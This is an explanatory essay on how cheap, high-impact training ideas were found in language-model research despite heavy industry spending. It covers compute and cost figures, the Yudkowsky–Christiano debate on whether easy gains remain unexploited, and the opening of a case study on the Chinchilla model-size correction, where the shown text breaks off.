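# Cheap, high-impact ideas in AI found despite heavy industry spending

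## How language models are trained, what it costs, and what counts as a cheap idea

Large language models are computer programs that learn to predict text. They have been the main business of the artificial intelligence industry since about 2020, and companies improve them by spending more on chips, data and electricity, and by finding better methods. Many better methods bring small gains or need costly trials. Between 2022 and 2025, when the industry was already spending heavily on research, researchers found a few that brought larger gains and were cheap to test relative to the budgets of the time. They showed that smaller models trained on more text could beat larger ones, that a model solves more problems if a user asks it to reason step by step, that one formula could replace an elaborate procedure for learning people's preferences, and that rewarding only correct final answers could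 teach a model to reason.

These cases may show that large, easy gains remain available even in a well-funded field with many researchers. Or such ideas may not work until models, data or hardware reach a certain point, after which somebody finds them quickly. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how models are trained, where the money goes, and when each idea could first have worked.

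### From text to a trained model

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It combines them with a passage of text in a fixed series of calculations to produce a probability for every possible next token. A token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. The parameters start out random, so the first predictions are useless. During pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, a program compares each prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The model that results after billions of tokens is called a base model.

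GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, is a convenient example because its developers published figures that companies now tend to keep secret. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes a model with 175 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. Most of the text came from a public archive of web pages, which the team filtered from 45 terabytes (compressed) down to 570 gigabytes. The team sampled the sources it considered better more often, so the training run covered less than half of the filtered web pages but went through Wikipedia more than three times.

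The standard measure of progress in pretraining is the loss, the average error of the model's predictions. The error for each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss is better. Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, *e* raised to the power of the loss, which is easier to interpret. On an old test collection of English text, GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5, compared with the previous best of 35.8 for a model without special training. A perplexity of 20.5 means that the uncertainty in GPT-3's predictions was, on average, about the same as in a choice among 20 equally likely words.

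Loss falls predictably as models grow. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models from under a thousand parameters up to 1.5 billion and fitted formulas, now known as scaling laws, that predict loss from model size, data and computation. In their fit, with every other choice made well, loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the computation lowers loss by only about 11%. The trend continued with little deviation over a further hundredfold increase in computation, up to GPT-3. This regularity is a large part of why cheap experiments are worth running, because a researcher can compare two methods on small models and make a fair guess about large ones. The guess can be wrong, as a later example from GPT-3 will show.

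A base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. It learns to do so in post-training, a later stage that also teaches it to reason or use tools. Much of this stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries outputs and training adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. The reward may come from a model of people's preferences or from checking an answer against a known solution. Jared Kaplan, who led the work on scaling laws and is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training, though models learn to solve science problems and write code in that stage (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). An idea for post-training therefore needs another measure, usually a score on a set of test questions, and such scores are harder to convert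 into a saving.

### Counting the computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations on numbers with a decimal point, abbreviated FLOP. A simple rule gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training performs on each parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the program uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 operations. Working backwards from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or another 4. For GPT-3, the rule gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues, who use the unrounded parameter count, get 3.14 × 10²³. The rule leaves out the step in which the model relates the tokens of a passage to one another, which Brown and colleagues put at under 10% of the total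 for models of this kind. For a mixture of experts, a model that uses only part of its parameters for each token, the rule counts only the active part.

The rule multiplies the number of parameters by the number of tokens, so the same budget can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. The rule doesn't show which is better.

Small experiments use far less training compute than flagship models. Brown and colleagues also trained a 125-million-parameter version of GPT-3 on the same number of tokens, using 2.25 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about one 1,400th of the full model's compute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists Google's PaLM at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times GPT-3's compute. According to company statements relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, about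 300 times GPT-3's compute, including post-training.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) converts FLOP into dollars by dividing by the speed that chips reach in practice and multiplying by the rental price. It assumes a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, of which pretraining achieves 15 to 35%, rented at $1.50 to $3 an hour. On those assumptions, a run the size of the small GPT-3 costs between $270 and $1,300, and one the size of the full model costs roughly $400,000 to $1.8 million.

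### Where the money goes

OpenAI had older chips in 2020, and it paid for much more than one training run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that the hardware used to develop GPT-3, including experiments, cost $4 million, and that the figure for its 2023 successor, GPT-4, was $90 million. The number of named contributors rose from 25 for GPT-3 to 284 for GPT-4. Salaries and shares for research staff made up 29% to 49% of development costs for the four models examined.

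Infrastructure spending is far larger. Capital spending means outlays on long-lived assets such as buildings, servers and chips. The data site Voronoi puts the combined total for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta at $94 billion in 2020, which is a rough baseline. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* puts it at over $416 billion in 2025, up from $251 billion the year before. In October, Fitzgerald (2026) tallied the companies' plans for 2026 at $720–740 billion in *Follow the CAPEX*.

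| Company | Capital spending, 2025 | Plans for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $134.7 billion | $220 billion |
| Microsoft | $118 billion | $170 billion |
| Google | $91.5 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Meta | $72.2 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $416 billion | $720–740 billion |

Other estimates for 2025 vary. Bloomberg puts the total for the same four companies at $359 billion, as reported in Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, by the research group Epoch AI, adds Oracle and reaches nearly half a trillion dollars. The companies also define capital spending differently. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft includes equipment acquired through long leases, while Alphabet, Google's parent, reports only cash payments.

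These totals are capital spending, not research budgets. The companies do not disclose what share goes to AI, and nearly $40 billion of Amazon's figure is for things outside its cloud business, such as warehouses and trucks. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that even most of the computing power that does go to AI probably serves something other than the leading developers' models. The totals show how much money the industry was spending while cheap ideas went unpublished. Measuring the effort that went into looking for ideas requires information about the developers themselves.

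OpenAI in 2024 is the best-documented case. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development and $1.8 billion on compute for serving users. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs, which produced the models OpenAI released, took about a tenth of the research and development spending. That means about 7% of the total went to final runs, 26% to serving users, and 66% to experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data, and models that were never released. These figures are uncertain because they rest on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year was over, and because Epoch AI had to guess how the company spread its research costs over time.

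The pattern also appears at two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu find that final runs took 22.6% and 12.3% of their research and development compute spending, respectively. The imbalance may be smaller in FLOP than in dollars, because experiments leave chips idle more often. Quoted training prices, including that of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, can therefore mislead, since a figure for the final run leaves out the experiments that came before it.

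The large developers could easily afford small experiments. OpenAI spent $4.5 billion in 2024 on research compute other than final runs, enough for more than three million runs the size of the small GPT-3 at $1,300 each. The budget has grown since. Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion in research and development compute for 2025 and reports that OpenAI has committed to some $50 billion of compute for all purposes in 2026. If these companies missed a cheap idea, it was more likely because nobody thought of it, nobody thought it worth a week's work, or the small experiment would have misled them.

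### What counts as a cheap idea

An idea counts as cheap and high-impact here if small experiments were enough to show that it worked, the gain was large, and well-funded organisations had existed for some time without publishing it.

"Small" refers to the cost of demonstrating an idea. Using the idea afterwards may still take a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars, and finding it may have taken many failed experiments. If one in a thousand $1,000 experiments succeeds, each success costs a million dollars on average, though only $1,000 of that appears in the paper. Any list of cheap successes therefore understates the cost of finding them, because most cheap failures go unrecorded. Many experiments also start from a model that someone else has already trained. Testing a new way of prompting GPT-3 cost almost nothing in 2021 but was impossible in 2019, before the model existed.

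The common unit for the size of an improvement is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to give the same improvement without the new idea. Epoch AI describes this as the drop in compute needed to reach a given capability. Because loss falls slowly as compute increases, a small reduction in loss can be equivalent to a large increase in compute. Under the 2020 scaling law, a method that cuts loss by 5% gives the same improvement as nearly tripling the compute.

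The third condition is about publishing because outsiders often cannot tell whether a company knew of an idea. "For some time" has no exact length. Delays of six months and five years both satisfy the wording but point to different readings, so the dates matter.

### Four dates

The history of an idea has four key dates: when it could first have worked, when somebody discovered that it did, when a description became public, and when developers widely adopted it. The discovery lag is the time between the first and second dates, and the two readings imply different typical lengths for it.

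The first date is the hardest to establish, because it depends on an experiment that in most cases nobody ran. One of the tests given to GPT-3, for example, asks for the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put a few solved examples in front. This raised the full model's accuracy by 10% but lowered that of the smallest model in the series by almost 20%. A researcher who had the same idea two years earlier, with only small models available, would have tested it properly and dropped it. The idea cost nothing, but it was of no use until a large enough model existed. Researchers can estimate such dates afterwards by trying an idea on older or smaller models, but the estimate depends on which models they choose and how much improvement they require.

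Outsiders can learn when an idea was discovered inside an organisation only if someone discloses the date. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic begins its case for new public metrics by acknowledging that the world cannot see what happens inside these labs. The proposed metrics cover the share of research that AI performs, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute, but none would show when an idea was discovered.

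Publication is the only date that anyone can look up to the day. Adoption is harder to date. Developers that release their models openly often describe their methods, so readers can trace how a technique spreads, but closed companies disclose less. Adoption can also come before a paper, because knowing that something works can be most of what a competitor needs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts two examples. Several other developers had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. A small academic team came close to reproducing the protein-structure program AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

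Outsiders can usually measure only the gap between the estimated date an idea became usable and its publication. This gap can only overstate the discovery lag, because a company may have known of the idea earlier and kept quiet. A short gap is decent evidence that people find ideas soon after they become usable. A long gap might mean that nobody had the idea for years, or that somebody had it and was already using it.

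## The view that large, easy gains lie unexploited

Companies pay researchers to have ideas, so when nobody thinks of an idea until years after it became usable, the delay needs explaining. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has an ordinary explanation. He thinks research communities leave even large and fairly obvious gains unexploited when the people who could find them have little incentive to look.

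He made the general case in *Inadequate Equilibria*, a short book from 2017, and applied it to AI in 2021 in long written exchanges with Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. MIRI (2021) published the first of them that November. The exchanges were mainly about how suddenly AI would transform the world, but much of the argument depended on whether a small group with a good idea can still get far ahead of a field where many others are working.

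### Why a field of research is not a market

The argument starts from share prices. If a share is obviously too cheap, traders buy it until the price rises, so an ordinary investor should not expect to find obvious bargains. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the book's opening chapter, Yudkowsky extends this reasoning beyond markets and calls the result inadequacy analysis. Bargains disappear because people who notice them can profit by acting, so an obvious gain can go unexploited for a long time when nobody who notices it can profit from it.

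MIRI's *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”* (2017) says the next chapter is about how a society can "end up neglecting obvious low-hanging fruit". Yudkowsky sorts the causes into three groups. Decision-makers may gain nothing from deciding better, they may have no reliable way to learn what others know, or everyone may be stuck in an arrangement that nobody can improve by changing alone. For example, authors may try to score well on a benchmark because reviewers expect it, while reviewers expect it because authors report it.

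Yudkowsky thinks even financial markets react slowly. In September 2021 he, Christiano and Cotra discussed a fall in share prices over the troubles of Evergrande, a Chinese property company he had been reading about for weeks. He argued that if markets with so many traders react late, nobody should count on foresight in AI, where far fewer people can act. The example was weak, because Christiano put the latest fall at 1.5% and Yudkowsky conceded that moves of about 2% were close to noise. But his point that fewer people can act in AI doesn't depend on the example.

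### Missed gains in AI before 2022

Yudkowsky's most direct description of inefficient research concerns machine translation. In November 2021, while he and Christiano were looking for something to bet on, he guessed that about 300 programmers worldwide worked on translation. He thought most of them were applying existing techniques to new languages or adding "some tiny mod" that beat the record by 1.2% and earned a publication. GPT-3 seemed to him to understand text well enough to translate it very well, if somebody found out how to tap that understanding. He added that people could go on "failing to notice this for arbitrarily long amounts of time". General-purpose chat models have since become good translators, so he was right about the ability. But they improved through larger models and general post-training, not through a translation trick that the 300 programmers had overlooked.

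The two argued longest about EfficientZero, a program from 2021 that learns Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. Its average score was 2.7 times that of the previous best method given the same amount of play. EfficientZero builds on MuZero, a program by Google's AI company DeepMind that looks ahead through possible moves by predicting what will follow. At each step, MuZero had a few numbers to learn from, chiefly the reward. EfficientZero also compares its prediction of the next situation with the one that actually follows, which gives it hundreds of numbers to learn from. Beth Barnes, a researcher who took part in the discussion, called this idea "super obvious", remembered people talking about it around 2018, and could not see why DeepMind had not tried it.

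Christiano's account of the case is less dramatic, and I think it supports Yudkowsky's argument more than either of them said.

Few people had been trying to learn Atari from so little play. The record in late 2020 belonged to SPR, a program from a small academic group that already made the fuller kind of prediction but lacked the look-ahead of DeepMind's MuZero. Christiano guessed that an academic would have expected a clear win from combining the two, but would have found MuZero hard to rebuild, so nobody combined them for about a year. The missed gain was real but moderate. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that a version of MuZero would have needed about four times as many frames to play as well, and Christiano suspected the true factor was somewhat higher.

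The board game Go saw a larger gain, by Christiano's own figures. Go programs had been improving by roughly 200 points a year on the Elo scale, a rating of playing strength. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, was rated about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, or sixteen years of progress in five. Christiano and colleagues report that, after allowing for faster hardware and a measurement method that favored AlphaGo Zero, he settled on about ten years ahead of schedule. AlphaGo Zero was also simpler than its predecessor, because it learned without any human games.

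Companies were not spending billions on Go or on learning Atari games from two hours of play. Christiano replies that large jumps happen where few people work and become rare as spending grows. For large, easy gains to remain in language models, something must keep researchers from finding them even when they are well paid to look.

### What could keep well-funded researchers from looking

One possible reason such gains go unexploited is the size of the final training run. Epoch AI suggests that leading companies may keep to proven recipes because a failed risk costs more in a larger run, while companies with less computing power have to take risks on methods that save it. At the chip speeds and rental prices that Denain and Wu assume, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs between $120 million and $560 million. Small trials are cheap, so the risk comes when a company uses a new idea in the large run instead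 of repeating a recipe whose results it can roughly predict.

Epoch AI also gives the best evidence against this view. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of computing power, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Caution may make such companies slower to adopt ideas, but it has not stopped them from making discoveries.

Academic researchers risk less money, but they answer to reviewers. Dong, in *The Center of AI Has Moved, Academia Has Not*, complains that talented people spend their best hours on "reviewer taste, rebuttal survival, benchmark cosmetics" instead of building deeper ideas. This is an opinion without data, but it matches Yudkowsky's description of the 1.2% improvement. A small addition to an accepted method is easy to defend in review because the author can point to the new part and the higher score.

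It is harder to get credit for removing part of a method than for adding one. Suppose a method has ten components and two of them do nothing. Testing the removal of each component would take ten extra training runs, or $13,000 at $1,300 each. Most of those runs would give worse results, and a successful one would yield a simpler method with the same score. Every team that copies the method also copies the useless parts. The work is affordable, but the reward for it is small. Direct preference optimization, which replaced an elaborate procedure with one formula, is the case that best fits this explanation.

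An outsider may also see that two methods belong together but be unable to build either, as happened with MuZero. In his September exchange with Christiano about how technologies advance, Yudkowsky made a similar point about AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's protein-structure program. Its ingredients had precedents scattered across the field, he argued, but only DeepMind knew how to combine so many of them. He also described a system that does not work at all until somebody tells its builders about one trick, such as batch normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady size during training. Until then, every experiment fails and the approach looks worthless. Christiano agreed that this happens constantly to individual projects, but said it does not happen to the leading ones, which have already found the easy gains.

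Few people may be seriously working on an idea even when many could test it. For years, deep networks were hard to train because the corrections passed back through their layers exploded or vanished. Yudkowsky's impression is that progress came once many researchers worked on the problem together, "rather than individuals being wistful for 30 seconds". He admitted he had watched from the periphery, and Christiano doubted that the episode Yudkowsky had in mind mattered much.

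### What people could have built with hindsight

John Schulman co-founded OpenAI and invented the reinforcement learning algorithm it used to train models on human preferences. According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of a late 2025 interview, he thinks a few people with full hindsight could have reached the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. GPT-3.5 was the model behind the first ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so his estimate implies that the field's oversights delayed it by three to four years.

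TeamDay concludes that the barrier was knowledge and conviction, not computing power, but Schulman's remark supports a weaker claim. He pointed to nanoGPT, a program that one person wrote and that runs on one machine. It reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, which has about 1/1,400 as many parameters as GPT-3. This shows that the programming takes few people, but not whether a small team in 2018 could have paid for the training. "Full hindsight" also covers everything the field had learned since 2018, much of it by training large models. The estimate therefore measures the combined value of that knowledge, not how easily anyone could have found it in 2018.

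Schulman himself gave a counterexample. OpenAI's Universe project collected video games and web tasks for training AI systems. It failed, and he now considers it a correct idea that came a decade too early. The idea went unexploited because the models of the time could not make use of it, not because people had overlooked it.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related argument in his June 2024 essay series, *Situational Awareness*. He argued that simple limits kept models from showing much of their ability: they had to answer hard problems almost at once, could not use a computer as people do, and had no lasting memory. He called removing such limits "unhobbling" and cited chain-of-thought prompting and RLHF as earlier successes. He expected especially large gains from letting models think for longer. OpenAI released o1 three months later, and models that reason at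 length and use computers are now standard.

His forecast was good, but o1 is poor evidence that labs neglect easy gains. OpenAI must already have been developing it when the essays came out, so the gain seemed unexploited only because the public couldn't see the work. Naming a missing ability is also much easier than finding a training method that supplies it.

Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI co-founder, has suggested why untried ideas might have accumulated. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that he divides recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and a new age of research from 2026. If scaling absorbed the field's attention for five years, other ideas should have received less of it. Sutskever has a stake in this account, because he has raised $3 billion for his own company, which has far less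 to spend than the largest developers. Researchers also published chain-of-thought prompting, direct preference optimization and the Chinchilla correction to model size during the age of scaling, so the field did not neglect other ideas entirely.

### What a better searcher could do

If many gains remain undiscovered, the pace of AI progress depends on how fast someone can find them, and a better searcher could speed it up abruptly. Ten undiscovered ideas that each had a compute-equivalent gain of 2 and worked independently would together raise efficiency by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. If researchers found two a year, efficiency would rise fourfold a year for five years. A team of people or AI systems that searched ten times as fast would find all ten in six months. Progress would then slow to the rate that new chips and new kinds of ideas allow.

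The example assumes that ideas can be tested as fast as they are produced. This is largely true of cheap ideas, since large developers can easily afford the small runs needed to test them. Confirming the ideas on a large model takes longer, and thinking faster doesn't shorten the run. But a single run can test several ideas at once, though they may interfere with one another.

In the 2021 discussions, Yudkowsky guessed that doubling the available hardware would bring advanced AI forward by only about three months, while Christiano equated a doubling of computing power with about a year of software progress. If these rates held steady, better methods would multiply the value of the same hardware by 16 each year on Yudkowsky's estimate and by 2 on Christiano's. Yudkowsky also expected software to matter more as AI approached human abilities.

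He expects the sharpest acceleration once AI systems improve the systems that do the searching. He compares this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron releases 0.999 new ones on average and grows if each releases 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value in the first case and grows about 22,000-fold in the second. A small difference in the quality of the searcher could therefore greatly change the outcome. But a chain reaction stops when it runs out of fuel, so even if the comparison holds, the number and size of the remaining gains set a limit.

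### From some missed gains to many remaining ones

All the missed gains we know of were eventually found. They show that the field was inefficient at the time, but each discovery also left one fewer gain to find. Past successes therefore don't show how many easy gains remain, since the list could be the same whether there are hundreds left or none.

Yudkowsky also has a separate, biological reason to expect large gains. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their biology, yet only humans build spacecraft, so he infers that a small change in design can "get a lump of capability out the other side". Christiano thinks that larger brains, and changes of a kind already under way in other primates, explain most of the difference. Even if Yudkowsky is right about the biology, it would show only that such changes exist. They could still be hard to find, since evolution needed millions of years.

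Yudkowsky also doesn't specify how often to expect surprises. When Christiano asked for predictions to bet on, he replied that, on his view, the future is mostly hard to predict. He also declined to discuss specific ideas for new designs because he did not want anyone to build them. His position is consistent, but it is compatible with any given year whether or not a cheap breakthrough occurs.

A bad incentive also doesn't prove that a gain is available. In *Living in an Inadequate World*, a later chapter of the book, Yudkowsky warns readers against finding one flaw in a system and concluding that they can beat it. If only a few companies have the chips to test an idea, it may stay untested for years without being an opportunity for anyone else.

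The number of undiscovered ideas could be estimated from how often separate teams find the same ones. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count the marked fish in the next. If two teams search independently and each finds ten ideas, five of them the same, the estimated total is 10 × 10 ÷ 5, or 20. If they share only one, the estimate is 100. The method assumes that all ideas are equally easy to find. In practice both teams find the easy ones first, which makes the estimate too low. Secrecy makes it too high, because a company that doesn't disclose an idea it has found hides an overlap.

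## The view that ideas arrive soon after they become useful

Christiano expects few large, easy gains to remain undiscovered for long in a field with many well-funded competitors. He explained why in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. The writer Scott Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that the essay took up arguments the economist Robin Hanson had made against Yudkowsky a decade earlier. *Takeoff Speeds* is about how abruptly powerful AI will transform the world, but its main argument applies to any improvement that many people want.

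Companies want their AI systems to be useful, so they measure usefulness and spend money to increase it. A property can change suddenly when people first try to improve it, but if thousands of people are already trying, someone has usually taken each step soon after it became possible. Christiano imagines a company that raises enough money to train a system that could take over the world. He argues that six months earlier, a rival with half the money could have trained a system that would transform the world without being able to take it over, and that the prospect of six months' profits would have been enough reason to do so.

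Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who took part in the 2021 discussions, explained Christiano's view using the Wright brothers. Their first flight was a sudden jump in the height reached by powered aircraft, which almost nobody was trying to improve. It did not change the cost of carrying a passenger a mile, which whole industries were trying to lower. Aircraft lowered that cost only after years of investment. By the same reasoning, Christiano can accept the jump in Go without expecting one in language models.

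### How competition shortens the wait

If each research group has a 20% chance per year of finding an idea once it becomes usable, a single group has an 80% chance of missing it in the first year. Ten groups searching independently have about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of all missing it in the first year, and about a 1% chance of all missing it for two years. Competition can therefore cut the discovery lag from years to months even if no group is especially clever.

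The calculation assumes the groups are independent. If all ten ignore the idea for the same reason, perhaps because reviewers would dislike it or because everyone trusts the same scaling law, they are little more likely to find it than one group would be. The bad incentives Yudkowsky describes would have this effect. Variety in how people search may therefore matter more than the number of people searching.

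Christiano also claims that most progress consists of many modest improvements. Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussions, appealed to the law of large numbers. If a field finds about 100 improvements a year, each worth 1%, together they multiply efficiency by 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7. In a typical year, chance would move the number of improvements by ten or so either way, so the yearly factor would stay between roughly 2.4 and 3. If the field instead found one idea a year on average, each worth a factor of 2.7, more than a third of years would bring no gain, and about a quarter would multiply efficiency by at least seven.

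Christiano accepted that AI had depended on large single ideas in the past. One was the transformer, the 2017 network design on which language models are built. By his reading of the original paper, it matched earlier systems at English-to-German translation with about a hundredth of the compute, and at English-to-French with about a tenth. In 2021 he said that such gains were getting rarer, and that in a few years he would be very surprised by a clever idea worth four times the compute, if it took little work to find compared with the effort already put into the problem. Yudkowsky expected more gains as large as the transformer's.

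### Where the comparison with a market fails

The argument that competition removes bargains works best for shares. It is weaker for research, partly because training methods have no equivalent of a share price, which combines the beliefs of thousands of traders into one public number. A researcher deciding whether to spend a month on an idea can ask colleagues, but cannot look up how valuable the whole field thinks it is.

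Traders can also profit from other people's mistakes by borrowing a share that seems too expensive, selling it, and buying it back after the price falls. A researcher who thought in 2021 that every large developer was using a bad training recipe had no comparable bet. Betting against the companies' shares would have been a poor substitute, because their value depends on far more than the recipe. The direct way to profit was to train a better model, which only a few organisations could afford.

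Secrecy further weakens the comparison with financial markets. A trader who acts on private information moves the price, which reveals part of that information. A company that acts on a private discovery may release a better model, but its competitors can see that the model improved without learning why.

Christiano's prediction also depends on how one defines a field. Yudkowsky points out that companies were investing billions in better software before AlphaGo, but no other team of about 15 people with a large company's chips was building a system like it. The same could happen inside a trillion-dollar AI industry. Judging whether competition should have found an idea requires counting the people who were in a position to try it, and total spending is only a rough guide to that number.

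### When a late idea was not a missed one

An idea can look overdue even though nobody overlooked it, and the simplest explanation is that it did not work earlier. Christiano observed that scaling keeps creating new easy gains, because some faults that do little harm in a small network stop a large one from training. Fixing them has almost no benefit until somebody builds the large network. Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, applies similar reasoning to the Chinchilla correction, the 2022 finding that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text. He suggests that the error mattered little until training runs became huge, and that researchers found it fairly soon afterward.

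Another possibility is that companies knew of the idea and kept quiet. Byrnes quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that every leading AI company regularly finds ways to get the same result for less. Amodei put most of these savings at a factor of about 1.2, some at 2, and a few at 10. Byrnes suspects that some of the gains Amodei attributes to better methods came from better hardware.

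Outsiders have trouble telling whether a company has a private lead. A commenter on the essay compared Gopher, a 2021 model family from DeepMind, with two openly documented families from 2023. Gopher reached the same scores on a common-sense test with roughly a tenth of the compute, which looks like a private lead of at least two years. But Byrnes replied that DeepMind had about 20 times as much text from books, so Gopher's advantage may have come from its data.

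An idea may also look cheap because others already paid for the work it depends on. Nanochat, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, trains a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. The $73 does not cover the years of work on chips and training methods, or the preparation of the educational web pages that the model learns from. The Chinchilla correction takes one sentence to state, but it may have been expensive to test, since Byrnes notes that exposing the error took a series of very large training runs.

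These explanations affect whether a better searcher could have sped up progress. Nobody gains by looking for an idea before it works, and a company that already uses an idea doesn't need to find it. If the main expense was earlier models and data, a cleverer team would still have had to pay for most of them.

### Remembering only the ideas that worked

Cheap ideas that work become famous, while the failures are mostly forgotten. In 2021, asking a model to reason step by step would have been one of many plausible things to try, though it looks obvious now. Suppose a researcher had listed 1,000 of them and needed a week to test each. At $1,300 per test, the price of a small GPT-3 run, the computing would have cost only $1.3 million, but the tests would have taken one person about 20 years. The limit on such a search is attention, which people can direct well only if they can tell good ideas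 from bad ones in advance.

Yudkowsky made two remarks that support this objection to his view. He said that if someone had described transformers to him before anyone had tried one, he would not have expected them to matter much. He also said that big changes to try are easy to find, but that ones that work are much harder to find. If people cannot recognise good ideas before trying them, failing to try one is not much of an oversight.

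Hindsight can also mislead people who think progress is smooth. After a surprise, someone can usually find a measure on which progress was smooth all along, and Yudkowsky complained that people did this with AlphaGo. The best protection is evidence from the time. If researchers wrote that an idea would probably work and had the means to test it but did not, hindsight does not explain the delay. Barnes's recollection that people discussed EfficientZero's main idea around 2018 suggests a delay of this kind, though a dated document would be stronger evidence than a memory.

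### Fast discovery and sudden jumps

Christiano and Yudkowsky were arguing about whether AI would advance smoothly, which is a separate question from whether easy gains remain unexploited. Byrnes agrees with Christiano about the gains but still expects a sudden jump. He describes one school of thought, which he loosely associates with Christiano, as holding that people trying to do something in machine learning soon get close to the best that their data and hardware allow. Another school holds that many improvements remain, which would take many thousands of person-years to find and would together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude. Byrnes thinks the history of language models favors Christiano's side, but he calls it weak evidence and says he has never trained a language model himself.

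Christiano's own 2018 claim, which Byrnes quotes, is bolder. He found it plausible that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and software tools of 2017 but none of its AI research, could nearly reach the state of the art in three years. That would mean 60 person-years could nearly match 27 years of research by a whole field. Schulman's estimate that a few people could have built GPT-3.5 years early assumes the reverse, later knowledge with older machines, and neither scenario can be tested by experiment.

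Byrnes makes an exception for entirely new approaches, and he expects one to replace language models. He thinks it will need very little computing power and will not depend on training data for its abilities, so researchers could test changes quickly. If they also approach its limits as fast as he thinks people usually do, a feeble first version would soon be followed by an extremely powerful one. Rapid discovery would then make the jump sharper. Christiano makes no such exception. He would expect a new approach to start out poor, like the Wright brothers' aircraft, and to attract money and competitors well before it became important.

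Christiano does not expect smooth progress to be slow. His 2018 essay defines a slow transition as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. To double in four years, output must grow 19% a year. At 3% a year, close to the recent rate, doubling takes 23 years.

Progress could be smooth even if easy gains lie unexploited. If ideas become usable at a steady rate and people discover each one exactly five years later, progress is as smooth as if they had found each idea immediately, but five years behind. Progress jumps when the delays vary widely or when a better searcher suddenly finds the ideas that have accumulated.

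### Five questions for the cases

In 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet that would distinguish their views, because both expected most existing trends to continue for a few years. Past discoveries are a better test, because the two views lead to different expectations about how those discoveries happened.

| Question | If easy gains lie unexploited | If ideas arrive soon after they become useful |
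|---|---|---|
| Could the idea have worked earlier? | Yes, often years earlier | Only shortly before someone found it |
| Did labs already know it? | Usually not | Often, if publication came late |
| What did it cost in full? | Little, even counting failures and earlier work | Far more than the successful experiment |
| How large was the gain? | Sometimes well over four times the compute | Rarely that large in a crowded field |
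| Are such finds becoming rarer? | Not necessarily, while many remain | Yes, as more people search |

The answers have to be read together. If an idea could have worked five years earlier but a company was using it for four of those years, it was not left unexploited. A very large gain is a problem for Christiano's view only if many people were in a position to find it and the full cost was small. The last question needs particular care because discoveries would look rarer if companies published less, even if their researchers were finding as many as before.

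## Model size against training data: the Chinchilla correction of 2022

On a fixed training budget, doubling a model's size halves the amount of text it can be trained on. A very large model trained on little text leaves much of its capacity unused, while a very small one soon stops improving however much text it gets. Researchers have to find the best split between these extremes by experiment. For two years, most developers put too much of the budget into size.

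### The rule of 2020

Kaplan and colleagues estimated in January 2020 that the best number of parameters grows as compute to the power 0.73, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." Because compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the number of tokens should grow as compute to the power 0.27. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text.

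Under this rule, tokens per parameter fall by a factor of 2.9 with every tenfold increase in compute. For GPT-3's training compute, the rule gives about 310 billion parameters and 170 billion tokens, or roughly half a token per parameter. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on more than 170 billion tokens. Other developers then built larger models without adding text.

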